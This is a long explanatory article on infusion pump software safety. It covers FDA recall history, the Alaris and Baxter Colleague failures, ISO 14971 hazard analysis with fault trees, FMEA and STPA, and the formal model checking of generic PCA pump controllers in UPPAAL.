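# Model-based safety analysis and certification of infusion pump software and other clinical devices

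## How infusion pumps work and how their software has failed

An infusion pump delivers a drug, nutrient or other fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Hospitals, nursing homes and patients at home use pumps for antibiotics, chemotherapy, insulin, pain relief and feeding. In most pumps a small computer controls the flow, and an error in its software can give a patient too much of a drug, too little, or none. Model-based safety analysis is a way of finding such errors before the pump reaches a patient. Engineers describe the pump's behaviour in a mathematical language, write down what the pump must and must not do, and have a computer check the description against those rules. Certification here means the official decision that a device may go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision after reviewing the manufacturer's evidence.

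### Kinds of pump and their parts

Pumps differ mainly in what pushes the fluid and who operates them. A large-volume pump, the usual bedside type, commonly draws from a hanging bag and moves the fluid by pinching a flexible tube with rollers (a peristaltic mechanism). In a syringe pump, a piston drives the plunger of an ordinary syringe, which suits small volumes. An insulin pump is small enough for a person with diabetes to wear. A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump delivers pain relief, with extra doses when the patient presses a button. Some pumps have no motor and use the pressure of a stretched balloon to push the fluid. The FDA white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) includes market research estimating that US healthcare settings had more than two million external pumps in 2006.

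The main parts of a PCA pump are a drug reservoir, a motor, a tubing set that runs to a needle in the patient's vein, sensors, a control panel and the controller software. According to the US clearance summary in the Innolitics database, Hospira's LifeCare PCA, a hospital model, uses a stepper motor to press on a drug vial and force the fluid out. The controller reads the keys and sensors, sets the motor's speed, keeps a log and runs the alarms.

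*Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes the sensors in a generic pump designed by engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA. Pressure sensors sit on the tubing on both sides of the pump, and a rise in pressure on the patient's side can indicate a kinked tube or a clot. Another sensor measures how well the fluid conducts electricity, and a reading outside the normal range can indicate a bubble or the wrong fluid, such as pure water. Several alarms may go off at once, so the software ranks them at three levels and displays the most urgent. An air alarm may outrank a blockage alarm because a bubble can injure the patient, while a blocked line may be only an inconvenience.

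Many hospital pumps also contain a drug library, which stores dose limits for each drug. The pump checks what the user enters against these limits. The hospital's pharmacy chooses the library's contents. Hospira's (2022) training material for the LifeCare PCA distinguishes soft limits, which a nurse can override after a warning, from hard limits, which a nurse cannot override. A barcode reader on the same pump identifies the drug and its concentration so that the software applies the right entry. Because the limits reflect what is plausible for a drug in general, a wrong rate that falls within them triggers no warning.

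### The course of a PCA infusion

Researchers work with generic pumps partly because manufacturers keep their requirements documents confidential. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is a public specification of a mock pump that builds on the earlier FDA and Pennsylvania work. No physician has reviewed it and its use for real devices is prohibited, but it describes the steps of an infusion in useful detail.

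A nurse switches the pump on, and the software runs a self-test. The pump sounds a tone, and the nurse presses a button to confirm hearing it, which shows that the alarm speaker works. Next, the nurse scans a staff badge, the patient's wristband and the label on the drug vial. The software checks that the nurse may operate the pump and that the prescription belongs to the patient, and it compares the prescription with the drug library. The nurse then loads the vial, runs fluid through the tube to expel the air, and connects the patient. If a pump has no scanner, the nurse types in the settings by hand. In a University of Pennsylvania demonstration, for example, the caregiver enters the dose rate, the total volume to infuse and the patient's details before starting.

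Once started, the pump delivers a slow background flow, called the basal rate. When pain builds up, the patient presses a button to request a bolus, a preset extra dose delivered faster than the basal rate. In the design by Arney and colleagues, the pump delivers the bolus only if it would not take the total dose above a set maximum and a set delay has passed since the last bolus. This delay, called the lockout interval, typically runs from a few minutes to an hour, according to *Patient-Controlled Analgesic Infusion Pumps*, a guide from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI. Morphine and similar drugs usually reach their peak effect within that time, so the patient feels the effect of one dose before the pump will give another.

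In Kansas State's example, the patient can receive a 1 mg dose at most once every six minutes. The button alone could then deliver 10 mg in an hour, so the nurse also sets a limit on the total. If that limit is 8 mg an hour and the basal rate is 1 mg an hour, a patient who presses at every opportunity receives seven doses. The pump withholds the eighth because the basal flow counts towards the total.

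The pump's response to an alarm depends on the fault. If the sensor detects air, the pump must stop before the bubble reaches the patient. For some other faults, the software cuts the flow to a trickle that keeps the vein open, and for others it continues at the current rate and alerts the nurse. Kansas State University's specification lists nine cases of ordinary use and twenty-four exceptions, including overheating, a corrupted drug library, a failed speaker, an empty reservoir and a nurse who walks away halfway through programming.

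### The record from 2005 to 2009

Over those five years the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency placed 14 of the recalls in Class I, its most serious category, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It placed another 70 in Class II, where the likely harm is temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote. The FDA white paper mentions "numerous injuries and deaths" but gives no count. In press coverage of its release, *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010) reports more than 500 deaths, while *FDA Calls for Reducing Infusion Pump Risks* (Simmons, 2010) reports more than 700.

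None of these figures measures how many people the pumps harmed. Each report records an event that someone linked to a pump, and the FDA accepted that some of these events resulted from user error. For two million pumps, 56,000 reports come to roughly one a year for every 180 devices, though that ratio depends on how many events hospitals reported. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence, because the same kinds appeared across manufacturers, pump types and places of use. The FDA concluded that many of these failures came from deficiencies in design, which could cause harm directly or lead users into mistakes.

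The FDA sorted the common problems into software defects, confusing user interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures such as cracked housings, dead batteries and fires. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm for a blocked tube, while others sounded one when nothing was wrong. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a pump whose "Start Infusion" key may sit beside the "Power" key, so a nurse trying to begin treatment could turn the pump off instead. It also describes a screen that does not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the pump expects kilograms and a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kg), any dose the pump calculates from weight will be 2.2 times the correct dose.

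The recall of the Alaris SE, a hospital pump from Cardinal Health, shows what the software problems looked like in practice. In 2006 the FDA's laboratories confirmed that the pump's keypad sometimes registered one key press as two, a fault known as key bounce, so a nurse who typed 4 millilitres an hour could get 44. The motor would then have delivered the rate on the screen, and a drug library would have caught the error only if 44 was outside the limits for that drug. The company's interim advice, repeated in the FDA's *Cardinal Health Alaris SE Infusion Pumps*, was to stand squarely in front of the keypad, count the beeps, compare the screen with the prescription and watch the drip for a few moments before leaving the room. US authorities seized about 1,300 pumps, which Medical Device Daily, a trade publication, valued at $1.8 million. They took only pumps at the company's own site because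 the FDA feared that removing those in hospitals would cause a shortage, according to its *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*.

The other case is Baxter's Colleague pump, which came in a single-channel version and a triple-channel version that could run three infusions at once. In May 2007 Baxter began shipping upgraded triple-channel pumps as part of a repair programme. If all three channels were running and a nurse did something that made heavy demands on the display software, such as changing a rate or overriding a dose limit, the pump could show an error code, sound an alarm and stop all three infusions. Baxter traced the fault to a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. It had shipped about 4,500 of the pumps and asked hospitals to stop using them five weeks after the first deliveries.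 When it announced in July that the recall was Class I, it had reports of 16 serious injuries at nine US customers.

Sounding an alarm and stopping completely is a reasonable response to an internal error when a pump is delivering morphine, but stopping endangers the patient when the drug is keeping them alive. The pump had also had an earlier defect of this kind. In November 2004, Baxter wrote to customers about a different software fault that stopped every channel in use, according to the FDA's recall database.

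The Colleague's longer history explains much of the agency's change of approach. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action*, the agency had worked on the pump's problems since 1999, seized pumps in 2005, and obtained a court-enforced agreement in 2006 that ended US sales. The pump had seven Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009. Baxter then proposed a correction schedule that would run until 2013, and on 30 April 2010 the FDA ordered the company to recall and destroy every Colleague in the country, perhaps 200,000 pumps. Hospitals still had until July 2012 to replace them. A regulator has few good ways to remove a defective pump once it is in thousands of wards, which is a strong argument for finding the defect before sale.

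### The 2010 initiative and the limits of testing

A week before the Colleague order, on 23 April 2010, the FDA launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative. It acknowledged that it had dealt with pump failures largely case by case and that this had not worked. It wrote to all manufacturers, warned them that new or modified pumps might need further risk assessment, and offered to have its own experts examine their source code before formal review. It also published draft guidance, finalised in 2014 as non-binding recommendations, that called for much more design and engineering detail in applications. That May it held a public workshop, and it supported the Generic Infusion Pump project, a collaboration with outside researchers on open models and reference specifications that any manufacturer could use. Inspectors later visited all 20 manufacturers on the FDA's register as of November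 2011 and saw findings improve, according to the agency's own progress page, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, which has the same title as the white paper.

Interest in models came from doubts about the existing methods of assurance. Regulators had focused on whether a company followed a disciplined development process and whether the finished system passed its tests. In an account of its software research, the FDA argued that a good process gives only indirect insight into the quality of the resulting program. Testing examines the program itself, but a pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, and the agency judged comprehensive testing to be beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Realistic tests also require a finished prototype, which is available only late in development, when design errors are expensive to fix.

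If a pump's behaviour depends on just twenty conditions that can each be on or off, there are over a million combinations, before counting the order and timing of events. The Colleague fault required three running channels and a particular kind of command at the same moment, so a test team could run thousands of ordinary infusions and never see it.

### Verification, validation and formal models

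Verification tests whether a device meets its specification, while validation tests whether it suits its actual use. A pump that calculates doses correctly from a weight in kilograms passes verification if its specification calls for kilograms. But if nurses on a busy ward keep entering pounds, the pump fails validation, and further checks of its arithmetic will not reveal why. The 2010 draft guidance therefore recommended validation tests in the setting where people will use the pump, whether a hospital or a home.

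Formal models are used mainly for verification. A formal model describes a system in a mathematical language precise enough for a computer to analyse. The FDA compared such models to the three-dimensional ones that let an architect's clients walk through a building before construction starts. A model of the bolus function would include whether the pump is infusing, giving a bolus or stopped by an alarm, the time since the last bolus, the amount of drug delivered so far, and rules for how each event changes those values. Engineers then state a property, such as "two boluses never start less than six minutes apart", and a program called a model checker checks whether it holds in every situation the model can reach.

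If the property can fail, the checker returns a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that leads to the violation. For example, in a design where restarting the pump after an alarm also resets the lockout clock, the patient might receive a bolus at minute 0, a kinked tube might set off an alarm at minute 1, and the nurse might straighten the tube and restart the pump at minute 2. The patient then presses the button and immediately receives a second dose. Each step is ordinary, and a tester would find the fault only by trying those steps in that order within six minutes. The engineers can repair the design and run the check again.

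If the checker explores every reachable situation and finds no such sequence, it has proved the property for the model. However, the pump's software may differ from the model, and six minutes may be the wrong interval for the drug.

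## Hazard analysis: from possible harm to a checkable requirement

A model checker checks only the properties that engineers give it. If nobody writes down that the pump must stop when there is air in the line, the checker can explore every state of the model and find no fault in a pump that pushes bubbles into a vein. Engineers get these properties from a hazard analysis, in which they work out how the device could hurt someone and what it must do to prevent that.

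### The vocabulary of ISO 14971

Manufacturers organise this work according to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity.

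*Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump*, by Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues, applies these terms to Kansas State University's open pump design. The sequence might begin when a patient presses the bolus button too often, or when the pump is badly calibrated. The hazard is an over-infusion of the opioid, the hazardous situation is an infusion that continues while the patient's breathing deteriorates, and the harm is cardiac arrest. If the excess drug runs into a tube that is not yet connected to a patient, there is a hazard but no hazardous situation. Under the standard, manufacturers must consider the foreseeable sequences of events that lead from a hazard to a hazardous situation, estimate the risk of each situation, and reduce any risk that is too high.

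A risk control is a measure that reduces a risk. Designers can remove the source of harm, make the harm less likely or less severe, or have the device detect a problem and raise an alarm. The opioid in a PCA pump can't be removed because it is the treatment, so the pump caps the dose over a period, and the hospital can add a monitor for blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide. Air serves no purpose in the line, but it can get in whenever someone changes the reservoir, so pumps rely on detecting it and stopping.

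Analysts sometimes classify the same event differently, one as a hazard and another as a harm. Thiagarajan and colleagues record air embolism (air in the bloodstream) as the hazard and tissue damage as the harm. The FDA, in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, classifies air embolism as a traumatic injury and lists air in the infusion line as the hazard. The difference matters little inside one company, but it makes two companies' analyses hard to compare line by line.

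### One hazard, three methods

Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works down to its causes. The analyst writes "air enters the patient's vein" at the top of the tree and asks what would have to happen to cause it. There must be air in the line, and the pump must also keep running while the air passes. The first branch contains the causes that the FDA lists, any one of which is enough: staff did not expel all the air before connecting the patient, the fluid path is broken or loose, the pump cannot release gas, or someone fitted an incompatible tubing set. The second branch contains a failed or dirty sensor, a wrong alarm threshold, and software that stops the motor too late. The analyst continues down each branch to events that the design team can prevent or whose frequency it can estimate.

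The tree can also be used to calculate probabilities. Suppose that air gets into the line in one infusion in 100 and that detection fails one time in 1,000. If the two events are independent, air reaches the patient in one infusion in 100,000. But an incompatible tubing set could both let air in and fit badly in the sensor. The two events would then tend to occur together, and the true rate would be much higher. The FDA asks manufacturers to look for such common-cause failures.

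Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction, from a part to the patient. The analyst takes each component, lists the ways it can fail, and follows the effects outwards. For the air sensor, a simple worksheet might look like this:

| How the sensor fails | Effect on the pump | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Always reads "no air" | Motor runs on, no alarm | Air can enter the vein |
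| Always reads "air" | Motor stops, alarm sounds | Treatment stops for no reason |
| Reads correctly but late | Motor stops late | Air enters if the delay is too long |
| Drifts out of calibration | Small bubbles pass, or false alarms | Either of the first two effects |

The second row belongs to a different harm, the interruption of a drug that the patient cannot do without, which was the danger in the Baxter Colleague recall. It is not in the fault tree for air because a sensor that always reads "air" never lets any through. However, FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so a worksheet like this can miss harm that requires both a loose tube and a bad sensor. Gonzalez-Atienza, Vanoost and colleagues, in *Electromagnetic Hazard Analysis Technique based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, recommend combining bottom-up methods such as FMEA, top-down methods such as fault trees,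 and structured brainstorming.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method in Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the view that accidents can happen without any part failing, when working parts interact badly. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In a pump, the nurse gives settings to the controller, the controller commands the motor, and the sensors report back. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, give four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the command "stop the motor", they are:

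- The controller does not send it although there is air in the line.
- The controller sends it when there is no air and the patient depends on the drug.
- The controller sends it too late, after the bubble has reached the vein.
- The controller lets the stop end too soon, with air still in the tube.

In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen. For the stop that ends too soon, the bubble may have moved past the sensor by the time the motor halts. The sensor then reads clean fluid, the software treats the air as gone, and the pump restarts with the bubble between the sensor and the patient, even though no component has failed. Arney and colleagues' written requirements for the generic PCA pump allow this sequence, because the air alarm clears when the sensor reading falls back, whereas the blockage alarm also needs a reset by the user. Their state machine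 for the air alarm does wait for a clear signal from the user interface, so in this respect the model is safer than the written requirement.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues argue that fault trees and FMEA date from before computers were common in engineered systems and suit computer-based systems poorly. Software does not wear out, and its faults come from mistakes in requirements, design or coding. The criticism is fair for an FMEA worksheet with one row per part, but weaker for fault trees, where an analyst can include a software error or a nurse's mistake as easily as a broken sensor. STPA adds a fixed set of questions for every command, so finding the awkward case depends less on someone happening to think of it. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues then turn each unsafe command into a written requirement and translate it into logic for a model checker. Their example was a software controller for a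 car.

### Tracing causes through a design

Large devices have too many components for anyone to follow every chain of causes by hand. Thiagarajan and colleagues described the open PCA pump in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which engineers had used for safety analysis mainly in aviation. Their model defines 121 component types and implementations. For each component, an analyst records which errors begin there, which pass through and which stop there. The program Awas can then trace an error forwards from its cause or backwards from the patient.

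In the model, the component that checks bolus requests stops the error "bolus button pressed too soon". An error from a miscalibrated pumping mechanism begins after that check, so a limit on bolus requests cannot catch it. A designer would need another control, such as an independent measurement of the flow.

The trace depends on what the analyst has recorded. The model also marks the bolus checker as stopping button presses by someone other than the patient, although the control is described as partial. One of the main protections in PCA is that a patient who is too drowsy to press the button receives no more boluses. A relative who presses it for a sleeping patient removes that protection, and the checker will accept the presses if they come at permitted intervals. A forward trace from presses by someone else would still end at the checker and show no route to an overdose.

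Thiagarajan and colleagues rely on experience, clinical trials and the medical literature to identify hazards, and do not expect software to do much of this work. Engineers have since begun to try language models on the task.

### The generic PCA pump: requirements in layers

The FDA and University of Pennsylvania team did its analysis by hand. It drew a diagram of the pump together with the caregiver, drug reservoir, tubing and patient, and listed the hazards of each element, such as blockages and leaks in the tubing. It also took hazards from ECRI's evaluation of PCA pumps and from international standards, including ISO 14971.

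The team first listed the hazards common to all infusion pumps, then those of small-volume pumps, and finally those specific to PCA. The requirements are grouped the same way, and a PCA pump must meet all three sets. To write them, the team read product literature and patents and consulted staff at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, Duke University Hospital and ECRI.

The top layer is short because pumps differ so much. It contains statements such as "The pump should transfer fluid at the commanded rate". The PCA layer is more specific. It covers the bolus size, the maximum dose and the delay between boluses, and it forbids changing any setting while the pump is running. A team designing a feeding pump could reuse the top layer and write only the rest. In 2009 the project released its list as a technical report, *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version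 1.0* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues). On its University of Pennsylvania website, *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, the project invites others to extend the work to volumetric, feeding and insulin pumps.

The team wrote no separate design requirement for some hazards, such as misuse in the home, where a pet may chew the tubing or a child may turn the knobs. The pump cannot recognise a pet, but it can detect the air that enters through a chewed tube. The team therefore relied on the alarms for air and blockage, a lock on the controls, and tubing placed out of reach. These measures deal only with misuse that a sensor can detect or a lock can prevent.

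### From "no air" to a number of seconds

The top layer also requires that the pump not push air bubbles into the patient. Nobody can check this requirement against a model as written, because it refers to nothing that the software measures or commands, so Arney and colleagues turned it into a time limit.

When the sensor detects a bubble, the bubble still has to travel down the tube. The pump is safe if it stops before the bubble arrives. The travel time is the volume of the tube divided by the flow rate, and the worst case is the pump's maximum speed plus its margin of error:

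T_stop < V_tubing / (S_pump + T_pump × S_pump)

Here T_stop is the time within which the pump must stop moving fluid, V_tubing is the volume of the tubing, S_pump is the pump's maximum speed, and T_pump is the fractional tolerance on that speed. For a tube that holds 0.5 mL, a maximum speed of 100 mL an hour and a tolerance of 10%, the worst-case flow is 110 mL an hour. Dividing 0.5 by 110 gives 0.00455 hours, or about 16 seconds. Without the tolerance the limit would be 18 seconds, and a pump that took 17 seconds to stop would pass the check but could still deliver air.

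The limit changes quickly with the inputs. At 1,000 mL an hour, the same tube allows only 1.6 seconds. The paper requires the limit to hold for the shortest and narrowest tubing that anyone could fit. Its controller model adds the bolus rate to the basal rate during a bolus, so the maximum speed has to include both.

The formula overestimates the time available to stop the pump in two ways. It uses the volume of the tubing set as V_tubing, but only the volume between the sensor and the vein matters. It also measures time from when the pump detects the air, although the bubble is already moving towards the vein before then. If the sensor needs two seconds to register a bubble, the software and motor have 14 seconds left in the example above.

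The resulting property for the model checker is that the pump must stop in less than a user-set maximum time after the air alarm. A checker can prove this for any maximum, so if someone enters 60 seconds for this tube, the proof will succeed but the pump will be unsafe.

### The FDA's four hazards and eight tables

The FDA's 2014 guidance starts from four hazards of the whole infusion system. An infusion delivery error means that the pump has the intended drug but delivers it at the wrong time, in the wrong dose or volume, to the wrong patient or at the wrong site. Incorrect therapy means the wrong substance. The other two are biological or chemical contamination and traumatic injury, which covers burns, cuts and electric shock as well as air embolism. Eight tables then give more specific hazards and their possible causes, sorted by source:

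| Source | Example of a hazard | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Uncontrolled flow | Pump sits much higher than the infusion site |
| Environmental | Electromagnetic disruption | Mobile phone or power surge |
| Electrical | Overheating | Faulty heat sink |
| Hardware | Wrong dose value entered | Protection against key bounce fails |
| Software | Error while running | Buffer overflow |
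| Mechanical | No alarm | Broken speaker |
| Biological and chemical | Loss of drug potency | Drug sticks to the device's materials |
| Use | Infusion stops too early | User forgets to resume after a pause |

Two of these causes match the Alaris SE and Colleague recalls, so the tables give every manufacturer some of the lessons of the previous decade. The tables overlap, though. A wrong number can appear on the screen because of a failed key-bounce filter (hardware), a stuck key (mechanical) or a user who presses a key twice (use), and a team that works through one table at a time may never consider the three together. The tables also contain small errors. The operational table lists "Bolus occurring after an occlusion" as a possible cause of a blockage, but the bolus is a consequence, because pressure builds up behind the blockage and pushes out a surge of drug when the tube clears.

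The FDA offers the tables as examples of how to do an analysis, and manufacturers must add the hazards that arise from their own pump's design. The agency recommends that they work through every stage of use, from loading the drug to infusing it, and search customer complaints, recall databases and adverse event reports on similar pumps.

### Insulin pumps

Insulin pumps raise different problems because the patient usually operates the pump, and both too much and too little insulin can be dangerous within hours. In *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump*, the FDA researchers Zhang, Jones and Jetley (2010) described an abstract pump with the functions that most products share and tabulated its hazards. They consulted manufacturers, users, clinicians, standards, the FDA's adverse event reports and workshops of the Diabetes Technology Society. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls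 of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the insulin pump analysis has five categories of hazardous situation: therapeutic, energetic, chemical or biological, mechanical, and environmental.

A follow-up article, *Generic safety requirements for developing safe insulin pump software* (2011), turned these hazards into requirements, some of them with parameters. A requirement with parameters might be that the pump never delivers more than X units in Y hours, with the manufacturer or clinician supplying X and Y. Parameters suit a reference meant for many products, because an hourly maximum that is safe for an adult could kill a small child. They also mean that the most dangerous decision, choosing the values, is made for each product rather than in the generic document.

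Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues applied STPA to an insulin pump to find the effects of electromagnetic interference. Earlier reports had linked faults in hospital pumps with mobile phones. In one from February 2006, a patient's phone rang and the pump displayed 120 mL an hour for a labour-inducing drug instead of the prescribed 20. A nurse noticed within a minute and the patient was not harmed. In other reports, a pump stopped or ran backwards with a phone nearby.

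The researchers added a step to STPA in which the analyst lists the sources of interference around the pump, such as phones, identification tags and base stations. They then followed the control loop down to the motor. The pump's processor sends the motor pulses that each turn it one step, and a separate signal sets the direction. Interference that adds pulses therefore delivers extra insulin, and interference on the direction signal can reverse the flow. The analysis produced six unsafe control actions and five interference scenarios. When the researchers traced the scenarios to the most severe low blood sugar, the most common link was an alarm that fails when the patient needs it. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis Approach to Analyse EMI-related Hazards and Prioritise Loss Scenarios* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2024), by the same four researchers, presents the method again with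 an insulin pump as the case study.

The FDA's environmental table already included phones as a source of trouble. The analysis added the route from the phone to the motor, and the possibility that the same interference disables the alarm meant to catch the error. An FMEA that examined the motor signal and the alarm separately could easily miss that both can fail together. However, the study does not show that other methods did miss this, because the researchers set out to recover already reported incidents and ran no fault tree or FMEA on the same pump. They state that STPA is much more effective than these methods, but cite only one case study, which compares it with FMEA.

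Their text also contradicts itself. One of the unsafe control actions correctly describes a glucose sensor that reads too high, which makes the pump give too much insulin, so blood sugar falls. In the matching interference scenario, the same false reading makes the pump give less insulin, and blood sugar still falls. An engineer who wrote requirements from that scenario would guard against the wrong error. STPA has no mechanism for checking the analyst's answers, though it prompts the analyst to ask the right questions.

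### Is the list complete?

According to Arney and colleagues, nothing demonstrates the completeness of a requirements list better than building a working system from it, because the builders usually notice the gaps and fill them.

This holds for requirements that the pump needs to work, but not for those that matter only in rare conditions, as many safety requirements do. A programmer who has no rule for what happens when the reservoir runs dry will soon have to ask for one. But a pump with no rule for a bubble that has passed the sensor will run normally on the bench, and so will a pump whose motor speeds up beside a ringing phone. Baxter's triple-channel Colleague was a working system when it went to hospitals. The builders are also likely to share the assumptions of the people who wrote the list. In any case, in 2007 the team had built only a model and had not yet tested a real pump against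 it.

The project's later statements are more cautious. The University of Pennsylvania makes no claim that its published material is complete or correct, and it leaves manufacturers responsible for verifying their own products. Zhang, Jones and Jetley called their insulin analysis "fairly comprehensive" and wanted more input from the diabetes community. Examining a single function closely can also reveal a new set of hazards, as Masci found in *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, which covers the software that reads numbers from the keypad.

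The FDA recommends that manufacturers argue separately that their hazard analysis is complete, describing the techniques they used and the results. It also suggests a traceability analysis, which links every hazardous situation to at least one control and every control to a test. The traceability analysis is mechanical and catches omissions, such as a hazard that was discussed but left without a control, but it cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the list.

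Accident and recall records come from outside the design team, so they can reveal such gaps. Gao and colleagues classified 70 Class I recalls of infusion pumps from 2001 to 2017. Inaccurate dosing was an important source of risk, and component failure was the main direct cause. They used their own categories and did not compare the recalls with the generic hazard lists. That comparison would have shown how many of the 70 causes an engineer could have found in the lists beforehand, and it is one of the few practical ways to measure how much a generic hazard analysis leaves out.

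## Checking a model of the pump controller

A model checker needs a description of the pump as well as a list of requirements. For control software, engineers usually describe the pump with a state machine. The machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as stopped, infusing, giving a bolus or alarming, and transitions lead from one state to another. A transition can have a trigger (the patient presses the button), a guard, which is a condition that must hold first (the dose is within the limit), and an action (the motor speeds up).

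### Clocks and two kinds of property

A plain state machine records the order of events but not the time between them. A timed automaton adds clocks, which all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and its guard can test a clock's value. To enforce a six-minute lockout, the automaton resets clock x whenever a bolus starts, and the transition into the next bolus has the guard x ≥ 6.

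A guard permits a transition but does not force it. If a paused pump may sound an alarm once x reaches 10, the automaton can also stay paused forever, and the checker will explore that possibility too. To force the alarm, the engineer attaches an invariant to the paused state, such as x ≤ 10, which must hold while the automaton stays there, so it has to leave at 10 minutes. Because clocks take any real value, a program cannot list every moment. UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for timed automata, groups clock values that satisfy the same inequalities and explores the groups.

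Most pump properties in this field take one of two forms. An "always" property must hold in every state the model can reach, for example "the pump is never in its self-test while a bolus request is active". A "leads to" property requires that whenever one condition occurs, another eventually follows, for example "paused for more than t minutes leads to a pause alarm".

A "leads to" property requires only that the alarm eventually sounds, so an alarm that sounds a day late satisfies it. Any time limit has to come from the model's invariants or from an "always" property such as "whenever the pump is paused, x is at most 10". A "leads to" property also holds if its first condition can never occur. If an invariant forces the automaton out of the paused state at exactly t minutes, then "paused for more than t minutes" never happens, and the property holds whether or not an alarm follows. Careful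 engineers therefore also check that the first condition is reachable.

### The 2007 reference model

The generic PCA model that Arney and colleagues published in 2007 consists of several state machines that exchange signals, with sender and receiver changing state together. A program translated the model into UPPAAL. The team drew on earlier formal analyses of CARA, the control software for a resuscitation infusion pump.

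The user interface has four states: stopped, started, bolus, and waiting for the controller to confirm a new setting. It forwards a bolus request only from the started state, so a patient cannot get a bolus from a stopped pump. The controller sets the motor's speed and has five states: stopped, started, setting, bolus and alarming. An alarm signal sets the speed to zero. When the alarms clear, the controller resumes its previous operation, and an interrupted bolus continues at the bolus rate. Each alarm has a small handler that is either active or inactive. An alarm manager keeps one queue for each of the three priority levels and sends the controller an all-clear signal only when all three queues are empty.

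The patient model has a variable for the drug level in the blood and a threshold below which pain returns. The body absorbs the drug faster than the basal rate supplies it, so the level drifts down, the patient presses the button, and a bolus raises it again. Arney and colleagues accept that real thresholds differ between patients and change over time. A larger limitation for safety is that the modeled patient presses the button only when in pain, so a proof that depends on this assumption does not cover a relative who keeps pressing the button while the patient is asleep.

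Before testing any safety property, the team defined three structural checks that need no medical knowledge. The alarm manager, which illustrates these checks, has two possible transitions when a medium-priority alarm arrives. One sets the displayed priority to 2 if it is 2 or lower, and the other leaves it unchanged if it is above 2.

The determinism check looks for states in which two transitions could be open at once. For each pair of guards leaving a state, a program called a SAT solver searches for values that satisfy both. If the guards were "2 or lower" and "2 or higher", the solver would return 2, where the pump could take either transition. The completeness check tests that every possible combination of values satisfies at least one guard. With "below 2" and "above 2", the manager would be stuck at exactly 2. UPPAAL has a built-in check for deadlock, when the whole system can do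 nothing more.

The first two checks examine only the guards, so they miss mistakes in actions. The published diagram of the alarm manager seems to contain such a mistake. Each queue is a fixed block of memory, and its position counter should return to the start when it reaches the end. For the high and medium queues, the new position is (tail + 1) % size, where % gives the remainder after division. The low-priority line omits the brackets and reads tail + 1 % size. By the usual rules, the remainder then applies only to the 1, so the position grows with every low-priority alarm until it points past the end of the queue. The Baxter Colleague recall came from the same class of error. The brackets may be missing only from the drawing, not from the model that the team checked.

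### Ninety-seven requirements and twenty proofs

The FDA later released a larger model of a generic PCA pump, built in Simulink and Stateflow, two commercial tools for designing control software. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) set out to check this model against the FDA's 97 safety requirements. The model has two parts. The State Controller runs the infusion, and the Alarm Detecting Component reads the sensors and reports faults. The team worked on the State Controller, which has more than 50 states and 100 transitions and reacts to about 50 events and hardware conditions. Its four state machines run in sequence: the self-test, the drug check, the programming of the infusion, and the infusion itself.

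No program could translate Stateflow into UPPAAL, so the team did it by hand, matching states and transitions one to one. They did not aim for an exact replica because the two notations execute differently. Their proofs therefore apply to the UPPAAL version, and whether they also hold for the FDA's model depends on how carefully the team translated it. Transitions for faults take priority over those for user requests, so if the reservoir runs out just as the patient presses the button, the pump responds to the empty reservoir first.

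Kim and colleagues' model restricts the pump's environment much less than the 2007 model does. They added an automaton that can send any input at any time, in any order, so a property that holds with this automaton holds whatever patients, relatives or nurses do with the controls.

The team sorted the requirements into four groups:

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalised and proved | 20 | The pump alerts the user if a pause exceeds t minutes |
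| Formalisable, but the model lacks the detail | 23 | The pump recalculates the remaining drug at the start of every bolus |
| Checkable only in the implementation | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Not formalisable | 23 | Breaks in the flow at low rates should be "minimal" |

Engineers can extend the model to cover the 23 requirements that need a more detailed one. For example, one requires the pump to stop after a fault without finishing its current stroke, but the FDA's model doesn't include strokes. Kim and colleagues suggest adding states for them. For simpler cases, such as the amount of drug remaining, they would mark a place in the model for a programmer to insert the calculation. The requirements that no one can formalise need rewriting first. One of them calls for "a clear indication" that the drug library is not in use, which engineers can't test until someone defines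 "clear".

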